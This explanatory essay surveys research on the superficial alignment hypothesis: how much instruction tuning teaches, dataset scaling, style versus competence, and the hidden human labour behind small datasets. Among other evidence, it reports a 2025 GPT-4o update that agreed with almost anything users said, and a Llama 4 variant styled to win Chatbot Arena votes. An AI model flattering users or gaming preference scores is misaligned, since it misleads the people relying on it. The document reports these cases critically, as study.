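In defense of small datasets, benchmark scores also depend on format. Gudibande and colleagues scored Natural Questions by exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence could count as wrong. They suspected a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Some of the drop from 20% to 15% may therefore reflect a change in style rather than a loss of knowledge, and the 6,000 short answers may have helped partly by showing the expected format. But format doesn't explain why the copies also failed to improve on exam questions and code.

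### Credit to the base model

The conclusions of Gudibande and colleagues are close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, although critics of LIMA often cite their study. They found that a larger base model raised accuracy much more than additional imitation data did. They agreed with John Schulman of OpenAI that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, and that tuning is a lightweight way of training it to extract what it knows. ChatGPT had learned more from its pretraining than LLaMA had, so they thought it unreasonable to expect a dataset about a thousandth the size of the pretraining text to make up the difference.

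The researchers did see a practical use for imitation. If two companies have equally capable base models, one can copy the other's assistant without paying people for demonstrations. The copies also became less toxic as they learned from ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. But the researchers warned against tuning a model on answers that require information it lacks, since this may train it to guess confidently.

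They objected to inferring a model's capability from human preference for its answers. They acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some benchmark questions in training, and that they had tried only supervised tuning, without reinforcement learning. These caveats affect the size of the gap between the tuned models and ChatGPT. They matter less for the comparison between a base model and its tuned copies, where benchmark scores stayed flat.

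### A power law for tuning data

Mohit Raghavendra, Vaskar Nath and Sean Hendryx disagreed with the hypothesis more directly. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they argued that tuning does improve a model's competence, and keeps improving it long after the model has learned the format. Nath and Hendryx worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, and Raghavendra did his part of the work there. The company has a commercial interest in the finding that more data keeps helping, though the researchers mostly used public datasets that others can check.

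The researchers tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time. They started with base models because the official chat versions had probably already been trained heavily on the same tasks.

| Task | Test | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 |
| Questions that need two facts | SubQA | 2,700 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | 10,000 |
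| Instructions with many requirements | IFEval | 5,000 |
| Ordinary instructions | IFEval | 15,000 |

The dataset sizes went from 0 to 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, until a dataset ran out. The researchers fitted the results with a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}, \qquad \text{or in full} \qquad P = aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. A larger $b$ means that additional data helps less.

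For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, they found $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. At 100 examples, the curve gives

$$19.47 \times 100^{1/7.66} \approx 35.5$$

and it rises to 48.0% at 1,000 examples and 62.4% at 7,500. Each doubling of the dataset multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.095. The 900 examples after the first hundred add 12.5 points, but the next 6,500 add only 14.4.

This curve supports the critics in that the model gained 14 points after the dataset passed LIMA's size, but defenders might reply that the first 100 examples, or 1.3% of the dataset, were enough for 57% of the final accuracy. The effect also varies widely by task. For code, $b$ is 23.43 on the same model, and the fitted accuracy rises only from 33% to 40% as the dataset grows from 100 to 10,000 examples.

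The fitted law is not very precise. Each curve has two constants fitted to at most five nonzero dataset sizes, so other formulas might fit about as well. At 1,000 examples, the mathematics curve gives 48.0%, close to the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues reported for a model tuned on that many. The gap is larger for the two-fact questions, where the curve gives 28% and the reported figure is 36%, perhaps because that test had only 100 questions. The mathematics curve would also pass 100% accuracy at about 280,000 examples, so it has to flatten at some point.

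Better base models also stayed ahead after tuning, and the curves for different model families did not cross. Raghavendra and colleagues took this as a sign that pretraining prepares a model to learn from later examples. Most defenders of the hypothesis would accept that interpretation.

### More examples or more training

Every model was trained for three passes over its data, so a larger dataset meant more training as well as more variety. The batch size (the number of examples used for each update to the model) also grew with the dataset, but not enough to keep the number of updates from rising. The update counts below are the number of examples times three, divided by the batch size.

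| Mathematics examples | Updates, 8-billion-parameter model | Updates, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 375 | 94 |
| 7,500 | 1,406 | 176 |

The smaller model got more than nine times as many updates with the full dataset as with 100 examples. The researchers had noticed that batch size had a big effect on small datasets, so they chose smaller batches for them, which helped somewhat. But they did not train on 100 examples for as many updates as on 7,500, so the curve mixes the value of new examples with the value of longer training.

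This matters because small datasets often need more passes, as the experiments by Moon and colleagues showed. Some of the improvement in the power law might therefore come from training the small-data models too briefly. Short training probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since repeating 100 problems many times can also make a model memorise them. To check for another kind of memorisation, the researchers tested the mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend.

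### A preference for wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and compared it with models tuned on a thousand examples of a single task. All the models had the same batch size and number of passes over the data, so the number of updates can't explain the differences between them.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA's examples | Accuracy, task examples | LIMA-tuned model preferred | Task-tuned model preferred |
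|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-fact questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using the same prompt Zhou and colleagues had used for LIMA. On mathematics, it nearly always chose the model that got fewer answers right. Raghavendra and colleagues attributed this to GPT-4o favoring chatbot-style answers. The mathematics model had learned a plain format, a series of small questions with their answers, followed by a row of hash signs and a number.

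The figures also give a minimum for how often style outweighed correctness. On at least 31.8% of the questions (46.5% minus 14.7%), the mathematics model must have been right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong. Yet the LIMA-tuned model lost or tied only 15.6% of the comparisons. If the judge saw the same responses that the benchmark scored, it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions.

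This is the clearest evidence that a model can have a high win rate and still be incompetent, but it covers only one judge and one task. On the two-fact questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model. Zhou and colleagues' judges were also mostly comparing advice, explanations and creative writing, where a clear and complete answer may be the better one.

The accuracy results can also support the hypothesis. A model tuned on a thousand relevant examples scored 46.5% on mathematics, about three quarters of what the fitted curve gives for the full dataset. LIMA's examples contained little mathematics, so the comparison with LIMA may mostly show that examples should match the task. The comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 had also suggested this.

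Chen and colleagues later gave the same kind of problem to models tuned on LIMA's examples, and the results varied by base model. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 5.8% on Llama-2-7b, but fell from 63.8% to 49.1% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.4% to 1.4% on Mistral-7B. The researchers took the last number in each response as its answer, which may have penalised models that kept generating text after solving the problem. Even so, LIMA's examples did not reliably make models better at mathematics, and may have made some worse.

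### Format first, reasoning later

To find out what the additional examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong responses from Llama 3 base models and from versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. GPT-4o labelled each response for errors in format and reasoning, and mathematics responses for arithmetic errors as well. One response could have several kinds of error.

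The models had mostly learned the format after 100 examples, but their errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the dataset grew. Someone who skimmed responses from a model tuned on 100 examples might think it could do the task, even though many of its answers would be wrong.

The researchers supported this with correlations. On Llama-3-8B, the total number of mistakes followed the number of reasoning errors very closely ($r^2 = 0.98$ for mathematics) and format errors somewhat less closely ($r^2 = 0.93$). These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only four versions of the model. It is also hard to get a word problem wrong without some mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so reasoning errors would almost have to follow the total. The counts are better evidence, because format errors had nearly stopped falling while accuracy still had a long way to rise.

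Defenders of this view can accept those counts and still deny that the model learned to reason from the examples. The model may already have had the ability and learned to use it more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both would produce fewer reasoning errors.

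They also tested whether tuning helps a model use facts from after its pretraining. They wrote 100 pairs of questions about news events since March 2023, each with a direct question and one that needed a further step. One direct question asked which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the harder one asked who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with one tuned to answer questions step by step, whose training examples used only older facts.

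| How the model received the new fact | Direct, base | Direct, tuned | Two-step, base | Two-step, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It did not | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Through further training | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

The researchers concluded that models are not limited to the knowledge they gain in pretraining, and that tuning for reasoning helps them absorb new facts. The table shows a large benefit, but part of it looks like learning to answer a question at all. When the prompt contained the new fact, the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, though it only had to repeat that fact. Tuning on LIMA's examples raised this to 58%, and raised the two-step score from 34% to 48%. General assistant training therefore accounted for a little over a third of the two-step improvement, and the step-by-step examples did better still.

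Defenders most often object to how critics interpret the hypothesis's wording. Zhou and colleagues claimed that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model whose knowledge came "almost entirely" from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues instead tested whether knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining and whether a few examples can *saturate* performance on a task. Both claims are easier to refute than the original. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that critics exploit such undefined terms, and proposes a more exact definition. The complaint is reasonable, but "sufficiently" was so vague that any critic had to choose a standard for it.

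### How much of a chat model is style

A different way to settle the argument is to remove everything but the style from a tuned model and see what remains. The last-layer experiment by Chen and colleagues was an attempt to do this. They added a correction $\Delta W$ to the base model's last-layer weights $W_b$, so that the scores of the possible next tokens at position $t$ became

$$\ell_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

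where $h_t$ is what the other layers have computed from the text so far. The correction can make a token such as "To" or "Therefore" more likely in a given context. It cannot change how the model combines information from different parts of the text, because that has already happened in $h_t$.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much of the chat model's improvement over the base model the correction could reproduce. Each share below is the correction's gain divided by the chat model's gain. Harmful requests are scored by the proportion of responses that got the worst possible rating.

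| Model | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | Avoiding toxic text | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13b | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 74% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

For the two Llama models together, the shares are 58% for mathematics and 78% for TruthfulQA. The researchers highlighted these figures, but the mathematics share was much lower on the other two models. The table supports the critics on tasks that need reasoning, and the defenders on tasks that need the right style of response. A model's safety behaviour can also be so shallow that later training easily undoes it.

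In one word problem, an alarm rings four times, then three times as long, then half as long as the second time. The base model rambled through a series of additions, while the corrected model broke the problem into steps and reached the right answer, 22. A change in style was enough to improve the reasoning, which blurs the critics' distinction between style and competence. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model again wrote tidy steps but left out the three sessions a week and answered 180 metres, while the chat model gave the right answer, 540.

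The chat and base models also differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the correction removed almost all of that difference. Later tokens were harder to match. This fits Lin and colleagues' findings for URIAL and suggests that starting a response in the right way is one of the easier things to learn.

The corrections even transferred between models. The researchers trained a similar correction on Llama-2-7b's output scores and applied it to the untuned 13-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on mathematics rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. If the correction had contained facts specific to the smaller model, it would probably not have helped the larger one this much.

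The shares are probably better read as estimates for this method than as fixed properties of the tasks. The correction was trained on questions from the same four benchmarks used to test it, including 1,000 mathematics problems. LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt didn't have this advantage, which may partly explain why the correction did better than either. The correction also learned from a finished chat model, so its results don't show that a small dataset would produce the same style.

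### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), thinks the defenders are right about pretraining but wrong to call what follows superficial. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that LIMA got "some important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons". He argued that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, which he said is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

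Lambert himself thinks post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compared it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then improves the car all season by working on the aerodynamics. His example was OLMoE, an open model he had worked on, whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged. He considers an improvement of that size far from superficial, even if the base model made it possible.

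Lambert thought the best counterargument was that large datasets can teach a model specific skills. Training on one mathematics dataset reportedly brought improvements with up to 14.3 million examples. But most of the gain came early, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems could then far surpass the result. Lambert took this as strong support for his view, since a few thousand problems seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch. He conceded that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and said it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining.

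*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model. A minimal set of demonstrations that taught only the structure of an answer was enough for the first stage, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. This supports the defenders' claim that few demonstrations are needed, but it also implies that such a set does not produce a competent model by itself. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that treating demonstrations as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse a distinction.

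Lambert later said in *Lecture 9* of a course based on his book that well-made open models were evidence against the claim that post-training is "just style", though they refuted it "only partially". One of these models, Tülu 3, learned from demonstrations and was then trained on comparisons. The comparison training improved its mathematics, code and instruction following as well as its chat scores. Lambert also defended style itself, arguing that a clear structure makes the same facts easier to use.

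The lecture also contains examples that support the critics. In April 2025, Meta announced that a Llama 4 model had placed second on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous responses. Meta had entered an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the version it released to the public later ranked far lower. Two years after LIMA, developers could still raise a preference score by changing a model's style. Olmo 3's developers instead released a version that scored better on mathematics, code and reasoning than the versions that did best with chat judges.

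### Whether the model does it every time

Competence on a benchmark is an average, and users also need a model to behave well consistently. Critics argue that small datasets are especially poor at providing this. An assistant can usually follow one simple request after LIMA-style tuning, but a request with eight requirements gives it eight chances to fail. If it meets each with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $k$ with probability

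$$p^k$$

A model that meets each of eight requirements 90% of the time meets all eight only 43% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it meets all eight 92% of the time. An improvement that looks small in a judge's rating of general quality can therefore determine whether the user gets what they asked for.

Some of the best evidence on whether small datasets teach only style comes from the instruction-following experiments in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. One training set, Conifer, contains requests with many requirements. One request asks for advice on cold-calling senior investors, and the answer must be a concise bulleted list that follows financial promotion rules and considers time zones, among other conditions. The test, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so a pleasant style doesn't raise the score.

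For Llama-3-8B, the fitted curve rises from 46% with 100 of these examples to 56% with 1,000 and 64% with 5,000. The model was still improving well past LIMA's size, and still failed on more than a third of the test. The warning about longer training applies here too, as does the defenders' point about relevance, because 15,000 ordinary instructions without such requirements brought the same model to only 49%. The fitted curves suggest that fewer than 300 Conifer examples would match that score.

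Long conversations cause a similar problem. A model that fails independently on 2% of its turns gets through 50 turns without a failure only 36% of the time. LIMA had about that failure rate after training on 30 conversations, but its test conversations averaged fewer than five turns, and MT-Bench conversations have only two. Neither test is long enough to show whether a model forgets an early instruction or repeats itself after an hour of work.

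Models tuned on small datasets also respond unreliably to harmful requests. On the harmful questions that Chen and colleagues used, Llama-2-7b gave the worst kind of response 66% of the time before tuning and 84% after tuning on LIMA's examples. The rate hardly changed on Llama-2-13b. It fell on Mistral and Qwen, but was still 68% and 17%. A plausible reason for the increase is that a model that has learned to follow instructions also follows harmful ones. The few refusals among LIMA's examples were evidently not enough to prevent this.

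Preference tests can miss such failures even in models with far more training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users said, and began to withdraw it three days later. As Lambert recounts, the usual benchmarks had looked good and test users had preferred the new version. Some expert testers had complained that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement. The episode is evidence against judging reliability by asking people which response they like, though not against LIMA in particular, since the update was not the product of a small dataset.

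Defenders reply that the hypothesis was never meant as a guarantee about the worst case, as a commenter on *MetaAI* had argued, and that specific failures have often taken little work to fix, as LIMA's added conversations showed. But users of a public assistant will make requests that no developer thought of, so finding the failures may take much more work than writing the examples that fix them.

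## The case that the human work was moved, not saved

A count of training examples leaves out the work of finding a model's failures, and it may leave out most of the work behind the examples too. LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's three both relied on material that other people had already written, judged or paid for. Critics can therefore argue that these projects moved human effort to places the count doesn't cover, without reducing it.

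Much of the evidence comes from researchers who worked on small datasets themselves. Zhou and colleagues credited the quality of Stack Exchange to its "active community members and moderators". Lin and colleagues suspected that the style they had copied for URIAL came from human feedback. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) distinguished data written by a base model from data written by a model that had already been instruction-tuned. Hewitt and colleagues asked whether base models had seen instruction data in pretraining. None of them concluded that the human work had merely been moved. Whether it was depends on how much each of these sources contributed.

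### Votes and moderation as human judgement

Volunteers on community websites wrote 750 of LIMA's 1,000 responses. These made up about 90% of the response text, or 614,000 tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person writes 500 words an hour, that is roughly 900 hours of writing that the researchers did not have to commission.

The volunteers also judged one another's work. LIMA used only Stack Exchange answers with at least 10 more upvotes than downvotes, so the 400 it selected had at least 4,000 net votes between them. When a question has several answers, the votes also rank them, much as InstructGPT's labellers ranked model outputs.

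Votes may in some ways be better than labellers' judgements, because many people who vote on an answer about programming or physics probably know the subject, while OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. But voters follow no common instructions. On Reddit they often reward jokes, which is why LIMA's researchers picked the stories by hand. Votes could replace a labeller's judgement only on a site whose users wanted roughly what the researchers wanted.

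For wikiHow, the researchers relied on moderators instead. Anyone can contribute to the site's more than 240,000 articles, but heavy moderation keeps the quality high enough that the researchers could pick 200 at random.

The half-point gain from LIMA's filters roughly indicates how much the votes helped, although the filters also covered length and style. The unfiltered answers came from the same moderated sites, so the experiment could not measure the moderators' contribution.

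The answers and votes do not count as human labels, but it is more accurate to say that LIMA reused human judgements than that it did without them.

### A borrowed assistant style

URIAL's examples also draw partly on human feedback. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, which they attributed to reward models trained on large amounts of human feedback. They wrote their own examples in the same style. If their explanation is right, three examples were enough to pass on a presentation that earlier human feedback had already shown readers like.

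Using different examples hardly changed the scores. On Mistral-7b, a different set of three scored 4.64 out of 5, compared with 4.63 for the original set. On Llama-2-70b, a single example about renewable energy scored 4.62, close to the chat version's 4.67. Plainly written examples had scored far lower on the smaller Llama model, so much of the benefit probably came from the style.

It is hard to say how much human labour that style represents. Lin and colleagues were guessing when they explained the lists (they wrote "presumably"), and people wrote numbered lists long before ChatGPT. The LIMA team chose a format for the answers they wrote themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it, after preliminary experiments showed that a consistent format helped. A small group could perhaps have found URIAL's style in the same way, with a few dozen readers and no reward model. If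 so, human feedback produced the style but wasn't the only way to get it.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Hidden labels are easier to trace in model-written data, because developers often disclose how they trained the model that wrote it. For *Self-Instruct*, the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. GPT-3, a base model, then wrote the rest in a loop.

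1. GPT-3 sees eight instructions from the pool and continues with new ones. Six of the eight come from people and two from earlier rounds of the loop.
2. A second prompt, with 31 of the original tasks as examples, sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and everything else.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and a response. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit. In the usual order it tended to produce inputs with the same label, so a task about detecting grammar errors would get mostly correct sentences.
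4. A program discards faulty or repetitive results and adds the remaining tasks to the pool.

The program measured repetition with ROUGE-L, a score for the overlap between two texts. In its common form it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the texts in words, and $L$ is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. Two ten-word instructions with seven words in common, in the same order, would therefore be too similar. The program also rejected instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process.

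The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every one a person had written, with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked 200 instances and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were acceptable and only 54% of the instances were sound in every part.

Wang and colleagues then tuned GPT-3 on this data. On 119 research tasks, the overlap between its responses and the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. Text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model that had learned from human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 new instructions, such as requests for emails and social media posts, and judged the responses themselves. The tuned GPT-3 gave an acceptable response about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001. Later InstructGPT models did better than both.

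This result counts against the view that the human work had only moved. GPT-3 had not been trained on human demonstrations or comparisons, so the human labels consisted of 175 tasks, though people also did some checking and designed the prompts and filters. Adding more instructions improved the ratings at first, but they almost stopped rising after about 16,000.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) is a much better case for the critics. It started from the same 175 tasks but used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write the new instructions and responses. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or about a cent each, and tuning LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With so few comparisons, either model could have been ahead by several percentage points.

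According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training data, by reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human comparisons. Scale sells labelling and has an interest in stressing the human contribution, but The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported that OpenAI's Jan Leike also described the model as largely equivalent to InstructGPT, though not identical. If OpenAI used about as much human data as it had for InstructGPT, text-davinci-003 was trained on some 73 demonstrations and 190 rankings for each of Alpaca's 175 human-written seed tasks.

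Wang and colleagues drew the same distinction when they compared their work with Unnatural Instructions, a dataset from the same month. Unnatural Instructions used text-davinci-002, so they saw it as distilling the knowledge of a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Dataset | Human-written starting point | Model that wrote the responses | Human labels behind that model |
|---|---|---|---|
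| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | GPT-3 | None |
| Unnatural Instructions | Tasks from Super-Natural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations and scores for model samples |
| Alpaca | 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | Comparisons, and probably demonstrations |

Self-Instruct also tested how much it helps to have an already tuned model write the responses. The researchers kept all their instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 write new responses, and tuned GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better in the human evaluation than the one tuned on GPT-3's own responses. The human labels used to train text-davinci-003 may not explain the whole gain, since OpenAI had also trained its later models on other new data, including code. But if 10% is even roughly the effect of those labels, they brought a moderate improvement, and most of the change from GPT-3 to an assistant had happened without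 them.

The same teacher model generated the long Alpaca responses that later beat LIMA's examples as training data for several base models, so that result also depended on human labels.

A tuned model's output may teach a base model to follow instructions even when that output contains no instructions. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo the first half of random web texts to complete. Base models trained on these completions learned to follow instructions. The researchers checked that the data contained nothing related to instruction tuning, but a chat model could still have left traces of its style in an ordinary article. However, Hewitt and colleagues got a similar effect from poems and recipes, so the tuned model may not have been necessary.

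Developers who avoid model-written instructions can end up with a weaker model. *Lucie-7B*, an open multilingual model, has one version tuned only on human-produced instructions and another whose data includes instructions written by ChatGPT. The human-only version does worse on certain benchmarks, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). The developers released it anyway to show what was possible without another company's model. Both versions also used templates that turn older research datasets into instructions, so the comparison isn't a clean test of human-written against model-written data.

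### Instructions inside pretraining

The last hidden source of human work is the base model's pretraining data. If that data included millions of instructions with responses, fine-tuning on a thousand more may only bring out what the model had already learned from them.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this in unusual detail. After the main pretraining run of about 6 trillion tokens, the developers trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, a stage they call midtraining. The mix included 1.1 billion tokens from the instruction-tuning data for an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 5 billion from Flan. Another 8.3 billion tokens were reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step. The developers wrote that they included the instruction data "to prime models for instruction-tuning".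 The Tülu portion alone has about 1,500 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

Some of this data combines several of the hidden sources. For one dataset, the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, itself a tuned model, rewrite volunteers' posts and comments from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions. This produced 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion went into the midtraining mix.

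Chat data also influenced which web pages the model was trained on. The developers trained a classifier to recognise good pages, using several collections of questions and answers, including conversations with chatbots, as positive examples. They used its scores to drop low-rated pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times. A page that reads like an assistant's answer was presumably more likely to be repeated.

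A user might not notice that the finished base model was trained on conversations. In early experiments, the developers kept the special markers that separate the speakers in a chat, and the base model began to print them. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the markers interfered with extracting the answers for scoring. The developers then kept the conversations in the training data but replaced the markers with blank lines, and the model stopped printing the markers.

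Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes another model like Olmo 3, pretrained in three stages on 11.1 trillion tokens. Its developers added math question-and-answer data in the second stage, and instruction and reasoning datasets in the third. In a separate data disclosure, Hugging Face also lists synthetic textbooks among the pretraining data.

These examples show that the practice exists, but not that it explains why tuning takes so little data. The best test would be to pretrain two models, one with instruction data and one without, and tune both on the same thousand examples. The Olmo developers ran a similar comparison during midtraining, with and without instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics improved most, from 43.1 to 48.7. But they removed both kinds of data together,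 and they measured the base models' abilities, not how many examples each would need to become an assistant.

Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on both Llama-2 and OLMo-7B. They could not be sure that Meta had kept instruction data out of Llama-2's pretraining, although Lin and colleagues had stated that none of URIAL's base models was tuned on any. OLMo-7B, a much earlier model than Olmo 3, was less likely to have been pretrained on such data. If that data were the main reason that tuning is easy, OLMo-7B should have responded less well to the unusual training methods, but the two models had almost the same win rate after training on responses alone.

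That is good evidence that a developer does not need to add instruction datasets deliberately. OLMo may still have seen instructions with responses, since ordinary web pages contain plenty of them in forum threads and FAQs. The win rates also compare each model with its own tuned copy, so they don't show that the two models became equally good assistants.

The dates support the same conclusion. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and the first version of the Flan collection appeared in 2021, so GPT-3 cannot have learned to follow instructions from it. GPT-3 still became a passable assistant after training on its own output.

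The explanation is harder to rule out for more recent models. The small Qwen base model that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, solved most of their mathematics problems before any tuning, while the larger Llama-2-7b solved very few. Differences in pretraining data are a likely reason, and some of that data may have closely resembled the test. Success with a small dataset on such a model is weaker evidence of how much human data is necessary than LIMA's results were in 2023.

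### What reuse costs the next model

Defenders of small datasets can accept nearly all of this history and still say that it matters little to a laboratory, which has to commission only the writing that doesn't exist yet. Stack Exchange users wrote their answers for one another, and would have done so even if nobody had ever trained a language model on them.

Ordinary web text can even supply the missing demonstrations. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) describes a method that uses a small set of human-annotated pairs to train a model to predict a likely instruction from a response. The model then generates instructions that passages from web pages could have answered. Some of the pairs are poor, so a further step selects the best. *REInstruct* (2024) uses web text in a similar way, starting with 3,000 examples from OpenAssistant, an existing open dataset.

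The second part of the reply concerns labels that someone did pay for. If a set of labels costs $C$ to make and $n$ models use it, and each model also needs new labels that cost $c$, the cost per model is

$$\frac{C}{n} + c$$

The original human work per model shrinks towards zero as more models reuse it. Alpaca's developers, for example, reused the 175 tasks from *Self-Instruct* in 2023, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) applied them to three base models. Generating 15,000 instructions for *REFINE-AF* took about 20 days of computing but no new starting examples. Counting all the work of writing the original labels against every model that uses them would greatly exaggerate the human effort per model.

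Reuse has limits, though. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms barred using its outputs to build competing models. The *Olmo 3* team liked a mathematics dataset that Llama models had written, but its licence was too restrictive, so they had a Qwen model write a new version, which took computing but no human labels. Copying also preserves the teacher model's habits. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because the answers it was trained on, written by text-davinci-003, were short.

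So the strong form of the argument, that the total human effort stays the same and only moves, does not hold. GPT-3 came close to a model trained on human demonstrations after people had written 175 tasks for it, without a tuned model to copy. A more modest form does hold. The thousand examples, or the three, are estimates of $c$, the new human work it took to make another assistant of a familiar kind when the web was already full of voted answers and other companies had already trained assistants. They are weak evidence about $C$ for work that no forum has discussed and no existing model does well, such as judging what a new gene will do to an ecosystem over decades. The first laboratory to try that would have to do all the human work itself, unless its model could generalise from labels for other tasks.

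## How to measure how little was needed: examples, bits and reasoning

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much data a model needed, because examples differ in length. LIMA's 1,000 responses contain about as much text as InstructGPT's 12,725. Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis and critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues also disagree about what the data is supposed to achieve. The defenders point to how far a model gets on a few examples and the critics to how much it still gains from more, so both can be right about the same model.

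*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, instead measures the length in bits of the shortest program that must be added to a model for it to reach a given score on a given task. Prompts, training sets and weight changes can all be part of such a program, so their sizes can be compared.

### The shortest program that solves a task

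A task $T$ has four parts, $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y}, p, \mathcal{S})$. In grade-school mathematics, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, all of which are strings of text. The distribution $p$ gives the probability of each problem. The scoring function $\mathcal{S}$ gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. For example, if the problem asks how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, "five" scores 1.

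A program $P$ reads a problem $x$ and returns an answer $P(x)$. Its score is its average result over the problems that $p$ produces:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathcal{S}(x, P(x))\right]$$

For mathematics this is just accuracy. Now choose a target $\delta$, such as 90%, and write $T_\delta$ for the task of scoring at least that much. The task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that manages it:

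$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of word problems without a language model has to contain everything it needs to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. It is presumably very long, though nobody knows how long.

The conditional form, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, lets the program use a model's weights $\theta$ free of charge. Only the additional instructions, examples or weights count towards its length. The difference between the two,

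$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

is the information that the model holds about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the same quantity could show how much the release of a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier.

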